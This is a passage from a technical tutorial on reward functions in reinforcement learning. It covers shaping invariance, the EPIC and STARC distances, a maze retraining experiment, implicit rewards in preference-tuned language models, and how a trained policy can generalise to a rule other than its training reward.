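Some translations also require less planning from the agent than others. The original reward function gives both roads an immediate reward of −2, so a courier who looks only at the immediate reward takes each one half the time. Under the logarithmic reward, the same courier takes the short road 97% of the time. The logarithmic reward is therefore better for an agent that can't plan ahead, even though it fails after the landslide.

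The observer can also make errors when estimating the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner that responds continuously to the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a recovered reward function that ranks policies in the opposite order. Suppose a softmax traveller takes the ferry 50.1% of the time and the train 49.9%. After 1,000 trips, the observed shares typically differ from the true probabilities by 1.6 percentage points, so the observer may conclude that the traveller prefers the train. An agent that exactly maximises the recovered reward would then take the train every time.

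If we know $\beta$ in meaningful units, we can conclude that the traveller is almost indifferent and the mistake hardly matters. But choices alone determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, so the traveller might instead have a strong preference and choose carelessly. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as we like without strengthening the preference it contains.

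### Combining the behaviour of two agents

Someone with two policies might also want to combine them. Abel and Ho use a picture of a rat to show why this is risky. One goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. The optimal path for each goal bends towards its small cheese. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, whereas the optimal path for collecting all three cheeses visits both small ones on the way.

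To illustrate how much value this can lose, suppose the big cheese is worth 10, each small cheese is worth 3, and walking reduces the total.

| Path | Walking cost | Big and blue | Big and pink | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the blue cheese | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Past the pink cheese | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Straight ahead | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Past both | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

For the combined goal, the average of the two optimal paths is the worst of the four.

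If we combine the goals by adding the two reward functions, we count the big cheese and the walking twice. The path past both small cheeses then scores 12, while the path past just one scores 13. The reward function for "all three" has to count the shared parts only once.

If we want the sum of two agents' rewards, as when two people's satisfactions should both count, we can get it from their softmax policies. Each policy's logarithmic reward equals the agent's own reward plus potential shaping, averaged over next states. Adding the two logarithmic rewards gives the sum of the agents' rewards plus shaping, which orders policies the same way as the sum alone. This works if both agents have the same $\beta$, discount factor and environment, and if the new agent plans afresh with the combined reward.

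### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

If a recovered reward function isn't equivalent to the original, we want to know how much harm the difference can do. Training a new agent and watching it is slow, covers only one environment, and can't separate a bad reward function from bad training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a distance that compares reward functions directly. Skalse and Abate use a related family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison).

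Both methods first remove potential shaping, then remove differences in scale, and then compare what is left. One way for STARC to remove shaping is to choose a fixed policy $\rho$ and replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\rho(s')\right]-V_\rho(s).$$

This is how much the outlook improves or worsens if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\rho$, as in Armstrong's construction with a reference policy. In the lift example, with "always press down" as $\rho$, the floor reward and the button reward both become the button reward, so the distance between them is 0.

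For a single choice, we can remove shaping by subtracting the average of the options' values from each value. STARC then rescales both results to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The next table compares the objectives from the first section with $U_1$. The last column gives the largest possible loss under $U_1$ from switching to a policy that the other objective ranks at least as high, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

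| Objective | Ferry, train, bus | Distance from $U_1$ | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_5$ | 23, 15, 3 | 0 | 0% |
| $U_2$ | 10, 10, 0 | 0.20 | 40% |
| $U_4$ | 10, 1, 0 | 0.27 | 50% |
| $U_3$ | 10, 0, 6 | 0.60 | 84% |
| $-U_1$ | −10, −6, 0 | 1 | 100% |

The only optimal option under $U_3$ is also optimal under $U_1$, yet $U_3$ is further from $U_1$ than $U_4$ is. The 84% comes from switching to the bus from a policy that takes the ferry 60% of the time and the train 40%. Both are worth 6 under $U_3$, but under $U_1$ the mixed policy is worth 8.4 and the bus is worth 0.

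Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment the largest loss, measured as in the table, lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance. The largest loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. They also prove that any other distance with this property differs from STARC by at most constant factors. The guarantee applies only to the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the distance.

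EPIC doesn't use the transition dynamics at all. It removes shaping with averages over states and actions drawn independently of one another. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward of a step that starts in $s$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all starting states. EPIC replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

Raising the potential of $s'$ raises the first term and lowers $\gamma\,m(s')$ by the same amount, and the potential of $s$ cancels similarly. EPIC then computes the correlation between the two resulting reward functions over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\text{correlation})/2}$. (With equal weights on ferry, train and bus, this gives the same distances as in the table.)

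EPIC can distinguish reward functions that are equivalent only in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions, "Path" and "Cliff", on a three-by-three grid. The two have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends. If it may slip, an agent with the Cliff reward accepts a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

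Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an agent can lose under $R_A$ by following an optimal policy for $R_B$, in any environment with finitely many states and actions:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if the optimal policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. With ten states, four actions and equal coverage of all 400 possible transitions, $K$ can be as large as 400. At $\gamma=0.9$, the permitted loss is then 64,000 times the distance times the size of the rewards, so the bound is informative only for very small distances.

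There is no matching lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance could provide one for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, they observe, every policy gets the same return, so even opposite reward functions cause no loss. (This assumes that the rewards depend only on the states.)

### Retraining agents on recovered rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested their distance in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward, then used each model to train new agents from scratch, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. An agent that follows its old policy in the altered maze runs into the wall.

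One reward model learned from numerical reward labels and another from comparisons of trajectories. The other two used *adversarial* inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and an imitating policy together. A fifth, hand-written reward function called Mirage equals the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The returns below are averages over nine training runs, scored with the true reward. Each distance from the true reward is measured first on transitions from random exploration, then on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

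| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

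Agents trained on the models close to the true reward did well in both mazes. The differences between the top three rows are probably due to chance in training, since the agents trained on the true reward came last of the three in the altered maze.

The adversarial models failed even in the original maze, where the policies trained alongside them had scored −5.4 and −5.1. The models' reward functions were adequate for the transitions those policies made, but an agent starting from scratch makes many others. This differs from the failures above, which occur even when a reward function fits the observed policy perfectly in every state.

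Mirage shows how much the result depends on coverage. Random exploration almost never reaches the spot with the false reward, so the measured distance is tiny. The mixed behaviour gets around the wall and then strays, so it reaches the spot often enough to reveal the problem. In a real application the true reward function is not available for comparison, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree.

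### Rewards in trained systems

The same translations apply to language models. Preference tuning makes responses that people prefer more likely, and often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the best tuned model is

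$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,r(x,y)\big).$$

This is a softmax policy that starts from the original model's habits instead of equal odds. Solving for $r$ gives an *implicit reward* of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Some tuning methods use this formula to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

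Suppose tuning lowers the probability of a bare "yes" from 60% to 50% and raises that of a full explanation from 10% to 40%. The tuned model still answers "yes" more often than it gives the explanation. But at $\beta=1$, the implicit reward is higher for the explanation (1.39) than for "yes" (−0.18). The logarithm of the tuned model's own probabilities would rank "yes" higher, because it reflects the probabilities before tuning as well as the effect of tuning.

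The formula assumes that tuning found the best possible model. In practice, a tuned model learns from a limited number of comparisons. Its implicit reward and a separately trained reward model can rank the responses in every comparison the same way and still score a new response differently.

Some AI safety researchers reject the assumption that a program trained with a reward function has that function as its own objective. The training procedure uses rewards to adjust the program, but the trained program is a policy, which need not contain the reward function or predict rewards. For example, designers add shaping rewards to guide learning, not because they value each step towards the goal. Since shaping preserves the optimal policies, successful training with or without it can produce the same program, and an observer then can't tell from its behaviour which of the two reward functions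 it was trained on.

The main reply is that training selects for reward. A program that pursued something else would get less reward whenever the two objectives conflicted, and training would correct it. After enough training, the program should therefore act as if it maximised the training reward.

This is plausible for conflicts that occur during training. But suppose the short road to town is always on the left while the courier is learning. "Turn left" and "take the quickest way to town" then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either rule. They lead to different behaviour only once the roads are swapped. Training with the short road sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right rules out "turn left", but not other rules that agree with the training reward in every situation the courier has met.
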